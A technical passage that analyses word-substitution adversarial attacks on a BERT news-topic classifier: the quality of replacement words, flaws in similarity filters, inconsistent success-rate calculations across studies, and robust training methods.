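PWWS draws its candidates from WordNet, but Chiang and Lee counted only 20.2% of its swaps as matched-sense synonyms. Another 75.4% were synonyms for the wrong sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. The count covered 26,600 swaps in 4,140 successful attacks. In one story about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate, PWWS replaced "blood" with "lineage" in a sentence about a scientist who had analysed the man's blood.

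An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different shares for the same number of swaps: 16.2% matched and 73.2% in the wrong sense. Both counts depend on software that predicts which sense a word has in its sentence, and its mistakes could put swaps in the wrong group. WordNet also divides some words into very fine senses, so a synonym from a neighbouring sense may still read well. Still, the raters in the study by Hauser and colleagues accepted 13% of PWWS's swaps in context, which isn't far from the matched share in either count.

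For the other sources of candidates, Chiang and Lee took the words that TextFooler had replaced in AG News items and generated 30 candidates for each. They used counter-fitted embeddings and BERT, which they ran both with the original word hidden and with it visible.

| Average number among 30 candidates | Counter-fitted embeddings | BERT, word hidden | BERT, word visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched-sense synonyms | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
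| Synonyms for another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Other forms of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 | 1.19 |
| Antonyms | 0 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 | 27.99 |

The attack considers 30 embedding neighbours for each word it tries to replace. On average, these include a synonym that matches the word's sense in the text for only about one word in every four or five. In a story about a private space team, the neighbours of "team" include "squad", but also "machine", "appliance" and "computers".

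The filters are supposed to remove such words before they reach the final text. Chiang and Lee also sorted the 49,510 swaps in TextFooler's successful attacks on the same BERT. Only 0.8% were matched-sense synonyms, 3.3% were synonyms for another sense and 5.0% were other forms of the same word. The corresponding shares among the raw embedding candidates work out at 0.7%, 3.4% and 5.2%, so the filters and the search together barely changed the mixture. If the filters did remove some bad candidates, the search for damaging words cancelled out the improvement.

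More than 0.8% of TextFooler's swaps may be acceptable, because nobody rated the words in the "anything else" group, and a replacement can be reasonable without being in WordNet's list. The raters in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, whereas fewer than one in ten of the swaps that Chiang and Lee counted had any of the listed relations to the original. Either WordNet misses many passable replacements or the raters were generous about loosely related words, and probably both are true.

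### Why the filters miss bad swaps

A word-similarity filter works only if good replacements are closer to the original word than bad ones. Chiang and Lee tested this by comparing matched-sense synonyms with one other kind of word at a time. They measured how well a similarity threshold separates the two groups with the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the results over all possible thresholds. A perfect filter scores 1, and they give 0.5 as the score for guessing.

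| Matched-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms for another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter is good at removing antonyms and random words, but it often lets through synonyms for the wrong sense of a word because each word has only one vector for all its senses. It also tends to rank other forms of a word above its true synonyms, so "recommends" can pass where "commend" fails.

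A higher threshold doesn't solve this last problem and may make it worse. Of the swaps that TFAdjusted made on AG News, 43.2% were other forms of the same word and only 4.3% were synonyms that matched the original word's sense. In an item about a referendum in Venezuela, it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" in the headline and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed" later in the text. Readers can easily recover the intended word from such swaps, which may help explain why people gave TFAdjusted good ratings for meaning.

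Chiang and Lee tested sentence similarity by replacing one to ten words in AG News items, using one kind of replacement at a time, and comparing each result with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Replacing words with random common ones still left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or more. Attacks often set their minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower, so many nonsensical replacements can pass. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms, and it made no difference whether a synonym matched the original word's sense. Even where the averages differed, the individual scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate good replacements from bad ones.

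The similarity scores are high because the two texts share most of their words, and because most sentence encoders are trained to recognise texts on similar subjects, with little training in telling apart texts that differ in only one or two words. Chiang and Lee compared stretches of 15 words around each swap, as TextFooler does. When they compared whole texts, the unchanged words counted for more and the scores were even higher. The DistilBERT encoder that A2T uses was better at detecting antonyms, but it also did poorly at separating right senses from wrong ones.

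These results seem to conflict with those of Hauser and colleagues, who found that people were much more likely to accept a swap when either similarity measure was high. Their 400 swaps, pooled from four attacks, included many unrelated words from BERT-Attack and BAE. Both findings can be true if similarity helps separate related words from unrelated ones but is little help in choosing the right sense.

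The grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 AG News items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found an average of 0.97 errors per item. It found none in an item containing "Michael Phelps winning the gold medal" and "sets a world record". TFAdjusted accepts only texts in which LanguageTool detects no new errors, so its reported grammatical error rate of zero follows from that rule and doesn't show that its texts are grammatical.

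### Keeping the topic without the meaning

All of these tests check whether a replacement preserves the meaning of the text, but a news classifier only has to identify the topic. When A2T changed "Wednesday" to "Thursday" in a story about space tourism, it made the story false but did not change the topic. Singh and colleagues report that all three of the attacks they compared replaced names in this way, for example by swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities. A classifier that moves a story to another category because of such a replacement is wrong, even though the story's meaning has changed.

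Replacing a word can change a text's meaning without changing the label people would give it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rated the sentiment of IMDB film reviews after attacks had fooled a RoBERTa classifier. Their ratings matched the original label for 93% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 82% of BAE's. One review complained that famous actors had appeared in one of the "dullest" films ever. TextFooler changed the word to "neatest", which reversed its meaning, and RoBERTa then classified the review as positive. Readers still rated it as very negative because the rest of the review made the opinion clear.

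In the same experiment, people also attacked the classifier by hand, with instructions to preserve the meaning and grammar. They fooled it on about half of the reviews, but other readers found the original sentiment in only 58% of the altered reviews that fooled it. Even people with a good command of English may find it hard to fool a classifier by changing single words without also changing the label a reader would give the text.

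News topics might survive synonym substitution even better than sentiment does, because so many words in an article point to its topic. Meng and Wattenhofer provide some direct evidence in *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They showed people 100 attacked AG News items and the 100 originals. Five people chose a topic for each text, and the majority choice was taken as the answer. Texts with no majority were counted as wrong. People got 90% of the originals and 81% of the attacked items right. The sample contained only successful attacks, so the classifiers had got all 100 attacked items wrong.

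People in the same study rated how similar each attacked item was to its original. The average was 3.29 out of 5, compared with 4.96 for identical texts. So they noticed a substantial difference but usually still recognised the topic. In one item, replacing "slammer" with "jailhouse" changed the classifier's label for a story about a convicted spammer from Science/Technology to Business. In another, replacing "killer" with "slayer" changed the label for a report of an execution from World to Sports. Neither substitution seems to justify the new label.

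This attack took its synonyms from WordNet and targeted convolutional and recurrent networks, not BERT. It replaced about 15% or 16% of the words, fewer than TextFooler usually replaces when attacking BERT, so TextFooler's texts may keep their original topic less often. Some of the nine-point difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 100 items.

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020) tested TextFooler and a new attack called CLARE, which fills masked positions with words from a language model, on 300 AG News items where both attacks had succeeded. People's answers matched the official topic for 71% of the original texts, 70.1% of TextFooler's versions and 68.0% of CLARE's, so by this measure TextFooler's changes made almost no difference to human readers.

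Before the attack, people agreed with the official topic 71% of the time, compared with 90% in the other study. The paper attributes the lower figure to overlap between categories such as Business and Science/Technology, though differences in how the researchers collected and combined the answers may also have contributed. The low starting point makes the test less sensitive, because some texts could lose a clear topic while others happen to move towards the official one, with little effect on the total.

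### Which changed predictions count as errors

The choice between the two standards greatly affects the result. When Hauser and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, accuracy fell from 94.57% to about 14%, a loss of roughly 80 points. If a successful attack counts only when it preserves the meaning, and 4% of them do, the loss is about three points and accuracy is around 91%. If it counts whenever people can still recognise the topic, nearly all of the loss remains. Accuracy would then be about 22% based on the human results from Meng and Wattenhofer, or about 15% based on those for TextFooler itself.

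These figures are illustrative rather than measured, because they apply human judgments from some experiments to attacks in another. The 91% also depends on the assumption that BERT would have withstood every attack that used only good replacements. TextFooler didn't search for such attacks, so it may have missed some that would have worked.

The case for the stricter standard is strong. The papers that introduced these attacks presented them as evidence that classifiers fail when the wording changes but the meaning does not, yet most of the altered texts don't keep the meaning. Some are so garbled that even the topic is doubtful. In one item about a private space flight, TextFooler changed "manned rocket" to "desolate bomb", which would partly justify moving the story to the World category. Chiang and Lee conclude that such texts are unsuitable for measuring a model's vulnerability because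 they aren't reasonable inputs. Hauser and colleagues would rather see an attack success rate of 10% or 20% with valid examples than 80% or 90% with nonsensical words.

But the looser standard fits the classifier's task. If most people can still tell that a clumsy text is about business, a good topic classifier should be able to as well. Real text contains mistranslations, typing errors and wrong dates, which don't change what an item is about. Poor replacements therefore do much more to undermine the claim that synonyms confuse BERT than the claim that BERT misses topics people can still recognise. On AG News, the second claim has fairly good support, although only from two studies of human labels.

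How much of a text's meaning an attack must preserve to be useful to someone trying to get past a filter depends on the text's purpose. A wrong weekday or verb ending may not matter if the text only has to attract clicks, but if readers have to believe a particular claim, the attack can't replace the names, places and dates in it, which are among the words these attacks change most readily.

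## How accuracy under attack is calculated and why studies disagree

Published figures for BERT's accuracy on AG News under the TextFooler attack range from 12.5% to 19.1%. Jin and colleagues reported the lower figure, and *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reported the higher one as part of TextDefender, a benchmark of defences. When Hauser and colleagues changed one rule of the attack, accuracy rose from about 14% to 71%. These differences come partly from the models, partly from the attack's settings, and partly from papers using the same name for slightly different calculations.

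### Success rate and accuracy under attack

Suppose a researcher attacks $N$ items. Let $C$ be the number that the model labels correctly before the attack and $R$ the number that it still labels correctly afterwards. The attack program skips items that the model already gets wrong, and they stay wrong in the final count. The attack succeeds on $C - R$ of the $C$ items it attempts, so

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{C-R}{C} = 1 - \frac{R/N}{C/N} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy on the attacked sample}}$$

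In Jin and colleagues' experiment, BERT labelled 942 of 1,000 items correctly before the attack and 125 after it. TextFooler changed 817 of the 942 correct predictions, a success rate of 86.7%. The rate can also be calculated from the accuracy percentages, as 1 − 12.5/94.2.

Two similar figures are easy to mistake for the attack's success rate. Dividing the 817 changed predictions by all 1,000 items gives 81.7%, which is the loss of accuracy in percentage points. Dividing all 875 wrong answers by 1,000 gives 87.5%, but this wrongly counts as successes the 58 items that BERT misclassified without the attack.

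The success rates published by Jin and colleagues follow the standard formula, although they describe the rate as the number of wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples, which could suggest the 87.5% version. On the sentence-pair dataset SNLI, TextFooler cut the accuracy of the InferSent model from 84.3% to 3.5%, and they report a success rate of 95.8%. The standard formula gives that number, while counting every wrong answer would give 96.5%.

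An attack's success rate on its own can make a poor classifier look robust. If one model's accuracy falls from 95% to 40% and another's from 85% to 40%, the success rates are 57.9% and 52.9%. The second model seems harder to attack because it had fewer correct predictions to lose, but both models label 40% of items correctly under attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore more useful for choosing a classifier.

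### Modification rate and query count

For a single item of $L$ words, Li, Xu and colleagues define the modification rate as

$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{w_i \neq w_i'\}$$

where $w_i$ is the original word at position $i$ and $w_i'$ is the word there after the attack. Papers then report an average over items, and there are two ways to take it. If an attack changes 2 words out of 10 in one item and 3 out of 60 in another, the average of the two percentages is 12.5%, but the attack changed only 5 of the 70 words, or 7.1%.

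How the modification rate is averaged makes a small difference on AG News. Chiang and Lee counted 26,600 swaps in 4,140 successful PWWS attacks. That is 6.4 swaps per attack, or 16.7% of the average item's 38.57 words, but they report a modification rate of 17.63%. Averaging the items' own percentages would give the higher number if the attack had to change a larger share of the words in shorter items.

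The groups also report different average item lengths. Jin and colleagues give 43 words, Li, Xu and colleagues 44, and Chiang and Lee 38.57. They may count punctuation and numbers differently, or Chiang and Lee's average may cover only some of the items. Nine changed words are 21% of 43 but 23% of 38.57, so the 22.0% that Jin and colleagues report for TextFooler and the 23.4% in Chiang and Lee's data may represent the same amount of rewriting.

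Failed attacks also make the modification rate ambiguous, because TextFooler can change many words in an item without producing an adversarial example. Singh and colleagues describe their modification rate both as an average over the test set and as the share of words changed in each adversarial example. These are different averages whenever some attacks fail. Leaving out the failures measures only the change needed for items on which the attack succeeded, which are presumably the easier ones.

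The query count is the average number of requests the attack sends to the model per item. Li, Xu and colleagues treat a higher count as a sign of robustness, since a failed attack goes through the whole list of words before it stops. But strict filters can lower the count without any change in the model, because they leave the attack fewer candidates to try.

### When the two accuracies come from different items

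The formula for the success rate works only if both accuracies are measured on the same items. Li, Xu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on all 7,600 test items, where their BERT scored 94.5%, but measured accuracy under attack on 1,000 randomly chosen items, where it scored 19.1%. The formula gives a success rate of 79.8% from these figures, while they report 79.6%.

Their figures imply that BERT correctly labelled about 93.6% of the attacked sample (19.1/(1 − 0.796)). The same calculation gives 94.0% for TextBugger and 93.8% for BERT-Attack, the other two attacks in the benchmark. Rounding doesn't quite explain these differences, so the benchmark may have used a different sample for each attack.

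A discrepancy of 0.2 points is harmless, but it can be much larger when the attack is weak. Let $a$ be clean accuracy on the attacked sample, $A$ clean accuracy on the full test set and $b$ accuracy under attack. Using $A$ in place of $a$ changes the calculated success rate by

$$\left(1-\frac{b}{A}\right)-\left(1-\frac{b}{a}\right) = b\left(\frac{1}{a}-\frac{1}{A}\right)$$

The error is proportional to $b$, the accuracy under attack. Suppose a model scores 94.6% on the full test set but labels only 90 items correctly in a sample of 100. If a strong attack leaves 15 correct, the true success rate is 75/90, or 83.3%, and the mixed calculation, which uses 94.6% as the clean accuracy, gives 84.1%. If a weak attack leaves 85 correct, the true rate is 5.6% and the mixed calculation gives 10.1%. The result can be negative if the sample is unusually easy. If 97 items are correct before the attack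 and 95 after it, the mixed calculation gives −0.4%, although the attack changed two predictions.

Hauser and colleagues report success rates on 1,000 items, but their clean accuracy of 94.57% has too many decimal places to be a share of 1,000. Their TextFooler results imply that BERT labelled 946 of the 1,000 items correctly before the attack. They ran TextFooler at several settings, and every success rate they published for it on AG News is a whole number divided by 946. No other total between 900 and 1,000 fits all the rates. The 84.99% success rate is 804/946, so BERT still labelled 142 of the 1,000 items correctly under attack, an accuracy of 14.2%. Their rates for PWWS and BERT-Attack don't fit 946, so accuracy under those two attacks remains approximate.

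The same calculation applies to Chiang and Lee's analysis of attacks that Yoo, Jang and colleagues had run over the full test set. TextFooler succeeded on 5,885 items (a success rate of 81.39%) and PWWS on 4,140 (57.25%). These counts and rates imply that the model labelled 7,231 of the 7,600 items correctly before the attacks, so its accuracy under attack was 17.7% for TextFooler and 40.7% for PWWS.

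Classifying 7,231 items correctly gives a clean accuracy of 95.14%, the same figure Singh and colleagues report for the pretrained BERT available through the TextAttack library. Chiang and Lee name that model as their target, so the two papers almost certainly describe attacks on the same BERT. Its accuracy was 17.7% under TextFooler and 73.17% under GAversary, Singh and colleagues' own attack.

### Four results for TextFooler

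With these conversions, the four studies can go into one table. The margins are 95% margins of error for accuracy under attack.

| Study | Items | Correct before | Correct after | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Version of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 1,000 | 942 | 125 | 12.5% ± 2.0 | 86.7% | Their own code |
| Hauser and colleagues | 1,000 | 946 | 142 | 14.2% ± 2.2 | 84.99% | TextAttack |
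| Chiang and Lee | 7,600 | 7,231 | 1,346 | 17.7% ± 0.9 | 81.39% | TextAttack |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 1,000 | about 936 | 191 | 19.1% ± 2.4 | 79.6% | TextAttack, with a limit of 30% of words |

Reported accuracies can be inconsistent even within one paper. Li, Xu and colleagues report in their main table that undefended BERT has an accuracy of 27.2% under BERT-Attack and 23.5% under TextBugger, but a later table lists 27.2% under TextBugger.

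### Sampling error

An attack on 1,000 items gives an estimate of what would happen on all similar items, and a different random sample would give a slightly different number. If $p$ is the accuracy under attack and $n$ the number of items in the sample, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 12.5% accuracy, the margin is ±2.0 points with 1,000 items and ±6.5 points with 100. Halving the margin requires four times as many items. The $n$ in this formula includes the items that the model got wrong before the attack. For a success rate, $n$ should be $C$, the number of items the attack attempted.

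When two studies use separate samples, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Jin and colleagues' 12.5% and Hauser and colleagues' 14.2% differ by 1.7 points, well within the combined margin of 3.0, so chance could explain the difference. Chance could also explain the difference between the 17.7% in Chiang and Lee's data and Li, Xu and colleagues' 19.1%. But the first two results are both clearly lower than 17.7%. Hauser and colleagues' result, the closer of the two, is 3.5 points lower, which is more than the combined margin of 2.3.

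Comparisons are more precise if both models face the attack on the same items. Suppose one model still labels 125 of 1,000 items correctly and another 145. With separate samples, the margin on the difference is 3.0 points, so a gap of 2 points could easily be chance. Now suppose the items are the same and both models withstand the attack on 115 of them. Only the first model withstands it on 10 further items, and only the second on 30. Items on which both models do equally well no longer add to the uncertainty, and the margin shrinks to

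$$1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{10+30-(30-10)^2/1000}}{1000} \approx 1.2 \text{ points}$$

The same 2-point gap is now larger than the margin. Calculating this margin requires results for each item, which aren't in the summary tables.

### One trained model

Sampling error reflects only the choice of test items. Each of the four results also depends on one fine-tuned BERT, and another training run on the same data would produce a different model. Valdes Gonzalez found that the random seed changes clean accuracy by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but accuracy under attack could vary more, because two models can agree on nearly all the original wordings and still handle unfamiliar words differently.

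Hauser and colleagues and Yoo, Jang and colleagues both used TextAttack's version of TextFooler, so the 3.5-point difference between their results may reflect differences between the two BERT models. The PWWS results support this explanation. PWWS had a success rate of 64.95% against Hauser and colleagues' BERT and 57.25% against the public one, leaving accuracies of about 33% and 41%. That difference is also well outside the margin of error. PWWS has no similarity thresholds that the two groups could have set differently, but they may have used different releases of TextAttack, which could also have affected the results.

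BAE's success rate was almost the same against both models, so the public BERT isn't harder to fool with every attack. The difference between two training runs may therefore be large under one attack and too small to notice under another.

Chiang and Lee acknowledge that they attacked one model once and didn't report how much the results vary with the seed or the training settings. They followed earlier papers in this because the attacks take so long. As a preliminary check, they fine-tuned three BERT models on AG News with different settings and attacked each on 100 items. Their conclusions about the quality of the replacement words held for all three. But 100 items per model are too few to measure differences of a few points in accuracy, so it is not known how much of the spread from 12.5% to 19.1% is variation between training runs.

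### The thresholds in the paper and in the code

According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the program that Jin and colleagues released sets the minimum word similarity at 0.5, but their paper gives 0.7. The higher minimum allows fewer replacement words, so anyone who follows the paper will probably get a higher accuracy under attack.

The sentence-similarity threshold is more confusing, because three different numbers stand for the same rule. The released program measures the angle $\theta$ between the two sentence vectors in radians and requires $1-\theta \geq 0.5$, so the angle can be at most half a radian, or about 29 degrees. Angular similarity normally divides the angle by $\pi$, and TextAttack's comment says that the original code left this out. With the division included, the equivalent threshold is

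$$1 - \frac{0.5}{\pi} \approx 0.841$$

Papers that give the similarity threshold as 0.5, 0.84 or 0.878 may all have used the same check, because an angle of 0.5 radians has an angular similarity of about 0.84 and a cosine of 0.878. Li, Xu and colleagues give 0.84 but describe the measure as cosine similarity. A cosine of 0.84 would allow an angle of about 33 degrees, slightly more than the original 29. Since they used TextAttack, they more likely kept the angular version.

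BAE's threshold seems to have been converted the same way. Garg and Ramakrishnan set it at 0.8, and TextAttack's version uses 0.936, which is 1 − 0.2/π. But Hauser and colleagues list 0.936 as a cosine similarity, as do Chiang and Lee. If TextAttack applies it that way, its version of BAE has a much stricter threshold than the paper's 0.8, which would help explain why it changes so few predictions.

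TextAttack's part-of-speech rule for TextFooler is also looser than the one in the paper, since it lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

Even careful summaries of these settings contain errors. Chiang and Lee list TextFooler as comparing each altered text with the original, but TextAttack's version of the attack compares it with the text just before the latest swap. This setting matters more than all the other differences between the four studies.

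### Measuring similarity against the original text

The usual check allows each swap to turn the sentence vector by up to half a radian. Two swaps in the same direction could turn it by a full radian, lowering its cosine similarity to the original to 0.54, and three could lower it to 0.07. With four or more swaps, the check guarantees no similarity to the original.

This is a worst case, but TextFooler does seem to move far from the original text. Jin and colleagues report an average sentence similarity of 0.57 between the original AG News items and TextFooler's versions, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees, nearly twice what the rule allows for a single swap. The comparison is rough because the check covers only 15 words around each swap, while the published average may cover whole texts.

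Hauser and colleagues tested how much this matters. They kept TextFooler's search but always compared the altered text with the original, and they tried several pairs of thresholds. They also ran the attack with no sentence check. The accuracies in the table use the count of 946 correct items.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity (cosine) | Compared with | Success rate on AG News | Accuracy under attack on AG News | Success rate on Yelp |
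|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | – | 88.79% | 10.6% | 91.40% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | previous version | 84.99% | 14.2% | 90.47% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | original | 24.95% | 71.0% | 49.22% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | original | 22.52% | 73.3% | 42.59% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | original | 11.63% | 83.6% | 25.18% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | original | 7.51% | 87.5% | 11.09% |

In its usual form, the sentence check hardly restricts the attack. Removing it lowered accuracy under attack on AG News by less than four points. Jin and colleagues found similar drops for BERT on film reviews, from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB.

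Comparing with the original text at the same threshold raised accuracy under attack from 14.2% to 71.0%, with the same model, attack search and source of replacement words. This 57-point increase is more than eight times the gap between the highest and lowest results in the four studies.

The effect was smaller on Yelp reviews, where the attack still succeeded almost half the time. Successful attacks on Yelp change 16% of the words, compared with 24% on AG News, so they probably depend less on drift.

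The stricter settings raised accuracy under attack further, to 87.5% in the last row. Raising the sentence threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 cut the attack's success rate on AG News from 22.52% to 11.63%. Raising the word threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 then cut it to 7.51%. Between the third and fourth rows, one threshold is tightened and the other loosened, so the small change in results can't be attributed to either one.

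Hauser and colleagues argue that the rule should compare the altered text with the original. This is convincing, since Jin and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example requires the altered text to be similar to the original, not to an intermediate version. In that sense, 71.0% is closer than 12.5% to what Jin and colleagues set out to measure in 2019.

The figures of 71% and 87.5% may overstate BERT's accuracy under synonym substitution. The Universal Sentence Encoder is poor at separating good replacements from bad ones, so a strict threshold also blocks acceptable swaps. TextFooler's search was also designed for the looser rule. It takes the most damaging candidate at each word, even if that candidate uses up most of the permitted change in similarity. A search that spread the changes more carefully might succeed more often at the same thresholds.

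### Adding the same rule to other attacks

Hauser and colleagues also gave three other attacks TextFooler's word-similarity rule, a minimum of 0.5, and ran them against the same kind of BERT.

| Attack | Success rate with its own rules | Success rate with the word-similarity rule added |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% |

Under its own rules, BERT-Attack succeeded almost as often as TextFooler, but only about a quarter as often once both had to meet the same minimum word similarity. BAE was left with three successes in 946 attempts, because few of the words a language model proposes meet both of the attack's similarity limits.

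This comparison is also biased, because the added rule suits TextFooler best. TextFooler takes its candidates directly from the word vectors that the rule uses to measure similarity, so most of them pass. PWWS takes dictionary synonyms, and some good ones may fall below the 0.5 cutoff. Hauser and colleagues give this bias as one reason for TextFooler's lead.

TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly because their constraints differ so much. The ranking of TextFooler ahead of BERT-Attack and BAE on AG News partly reflects how much each attack is allowed to change the text.

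### TextDefender's four limits

Li, Xu and colleagues wanted to compare ways of defending BERT and found that earlier papers had tested each defence under different conditions. They therefore fixed four limits for every attack in their benchmark:

- The altered text must have a similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- The attack may consider at most 50 candidates for each word.
- It may change at most 30% of the words in an AG News item, or 10% in an IMDB review.
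- It may send at most 50 queries for every word in the text.

They chose the limits on the number of candidates and the share of changed words by experiment. They held the share at 30% and varied the number of candidates from 10 to 70 for five attacks on BERT. Accuracy fell as the number rose, but very little once it passed 50. TextFooler already uses 50 candidates in Jin and colleagues' paper and in TextAttack, so this setting can't explain the differences in the table of four studies. It would matter for a study that used only 10 or 20 to save time.

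The tests behind these limits used modified versions of the familiar attacks, however. Li, Xu and colleagues made most of the attacks, including PWWS, which normally uses dictionary synonyms, choose candidates from the nearest neighbours in the same table of word vectors. Readers therefore can't tell from an attack's name alone which words it was allowed to use.

The limit on changed words allows 13 swaps in a 44-word item. TextFooler normally has no such limit and changes nine or ten words on average, so the limit stops only attacks that need unusually many swaps. This may be why TextDefender's 19.1% is the highest of the four results, but the difference from the 17.7% without a limit is within the margin of error.

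Li, Xu and colleagues give two reasons for limiting how many words an attack may replace. Too many changes make the text less similar to the original, and defences can hardly withstand an attack that may replace every word. The second reason is a matter of convenience, since a real attacker wouldn't limit the changes to help the defence. However, if every defence scored close to zero, the benchmark couldn't show which one is better.

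The query limit has almost no effect on TextFooler. For a 44-word item the limit is 2,200 queries, and TextFooler used 317 on average against the undefended BERT. Even if it tried 50 candidates for every word, it would need 2,245 queries, only 45 more than the limit. The limit mainly affects genetic algorithms and similar searches, which often need thousands of queries per item. Li, Xu and colleagues tried two of these and left them out because they were slow and did poorly under the limit. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy only under attacks that choose replacements one word at a time.

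The similarity limit in Li, Xu and colleagues' study may not work as described. They define it as a minimum similarity between the original and the final altered text, the same rule that raised accuracy to 71.0% in Hauser and colleagues' experiment. Yet Li, Xu and colleagues' BERT kept only 19.1% accuracy, close to the results for TextAttack's usual version of TextFooler. Their program probably kept the library's default and compared each text with the previous one.

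The undefended BERT did slightly better under the other two attacks in the benchmark.

| Attack on undefended BERT | Accuracy under attack | Success rate | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 19.1% | 79.6% | 317 |
| TextBugger | 23.5% | 75.0% | 321 |
| BERT-Attack | 27.2% | 71.0% | 339 |

Accuracy varies less across the benchmark's three attacks than across the four in Hauser and colleagues' comparison, where it ranged from about 14% to 81%. This is partly because the benchmark includes no attack as heavily restricted as BAE. BERT-Attack also lowered accuracy less in the benchmark than in Hauser and colleagues' test, where it ran under its own looser limits and accuracy fell to roughly 19.5%.

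### Rules for the defender

TextDefender also restricts what information a defence may use and how it combines predictions. Some defences train the model on the same synonym lists as the attack. Since a defender can't normally know an attacker's list, the benchmark gives the two sides different ones. The attacker's list comes from counter-fitted embeddings and the defender's from ordinary word vectors. Even so, about 70% of the words in the defender's list also occur in the attacker's, and for those words the attacker's list includes 73% of the defender's synonyms.

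Some defences classify several randomly altered copies of each text and combine the predictions, either by averaging the model's scores or by counting each copy's predicted topic as a vote. With voting, nearly all the copies often agree, so the reported confidence is close to 100% and barely changes when the attacker swaps a word. TextFooler then has nothing to guide its search and stops trying to replace that word. For a defence called SAFER, voting instead of averaging raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%.

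Li, Xu and colleagues think most of that gain comes from withholding information from the attack, and they recommend averaging for published comparisons. This is sensible because an attack that doesn't need confidence scores might still find many of the same errors. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on what the classifier returns, even when the underlying model stays the same.

### What a comparable report has to state

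Two accuracies under attack can be compared only if the reader can tell what was the same and what was different. For a word-substitution attack on a news classifier, a report would have to give at least the following:

- The trained model itself, or its training settings, and the results of several training runs if the aim is to compare training methods.
- The test items attacked, with the number labelled correctly before and after the attack on those same items.
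- The attack program and its version, the source of replacement words and the number of candidates per word.
- Each similarity threshold with its unit, the length of text it covers and whether the check compares with the original or the previous version.
- Any limits on changed words and queries, and whether the averages include failed attacks.
- What the classifier returns to the attacker.

Publishing the altered texts and the result for each item would let others recalculate the rates and compare results more precisely on shared items. Yoo, Jang and colleagues released such a dataset, and Chiang and Lee used it to study the replacement words without rerunning the attacks.

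TextFooler's attack on the public BERT covered all 7,600 test items. The model labelled 7,231 of them correctly before the attack and 1,346 after it. For each word, the attack could try up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. Each swap could turn the sentence vector, measured over 15 words, by at most half a radian from the previous version. The attack could change any number of words, make any number of queries and see the model's confidence scores. The results come from one training run.

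## What robust training does to the two accuracies

Robust training adds altered versions of the news items to the originals used in ordinary fine-tuning, so that BERT learns to predict the right topic even when the wording changes. On AG News, some of these methods more than double accuracy under attack with hardly any effect on clean accuracy. The methods differ mainly in whether they change the words themselves, change the vectors that represent the words, or blend a word's vector with those of its synonyms.

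### Training on attacked texts

The most direct method is to attack the training items, give the altered texts their original labels and train on both versions. Yoo and Qi do this in A2T. With $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $L$ for the training loss, they look for

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training items, $A(\theta,x,y)$ is the text that the attack produces from item $x$, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to attacked texts, which Yoo and Qi set to 1.

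The attack's output depends on $\theta$, so texts that fooled the model early in training may no longer do so later. Yoo and Qi therefore run new attacks during training. After one ordinary pass over the data, they make three more, and before each of these they shuffle the data and attack items until the successful attacks amount to 20% of the training set. On film reviews, this share gave a more robust model than larger shares did.

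### Shifting the word vectors

Attacking thousands of texts is slow. A cheaper method leaves the words alone and shifts their input vectors. There is no word halfway between "profit" and "earnings", but a vector can move by any amount, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. PGD (projected gradient descent) and FreeLB both work this way. Li, Xu and colleagues write their objective as

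$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where $X$ holds the item's word vectors, $\delta$ is the shift and $\epsilon$ is its largest permitted size. The inner maximum is the most harmful shift within the limit. The outer minimum is the set of parameters that keeps the loss low even there.

Finding the most harmful shift exactly would take too long, so the program approximates it in small steps:

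$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\lVert g(\delta_t)\rVert}\right)$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the shift is $g$. Dividing $g$ by its length makes every step $\alpha$ long, and $\Pi$ shrinks the shift to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer than that.

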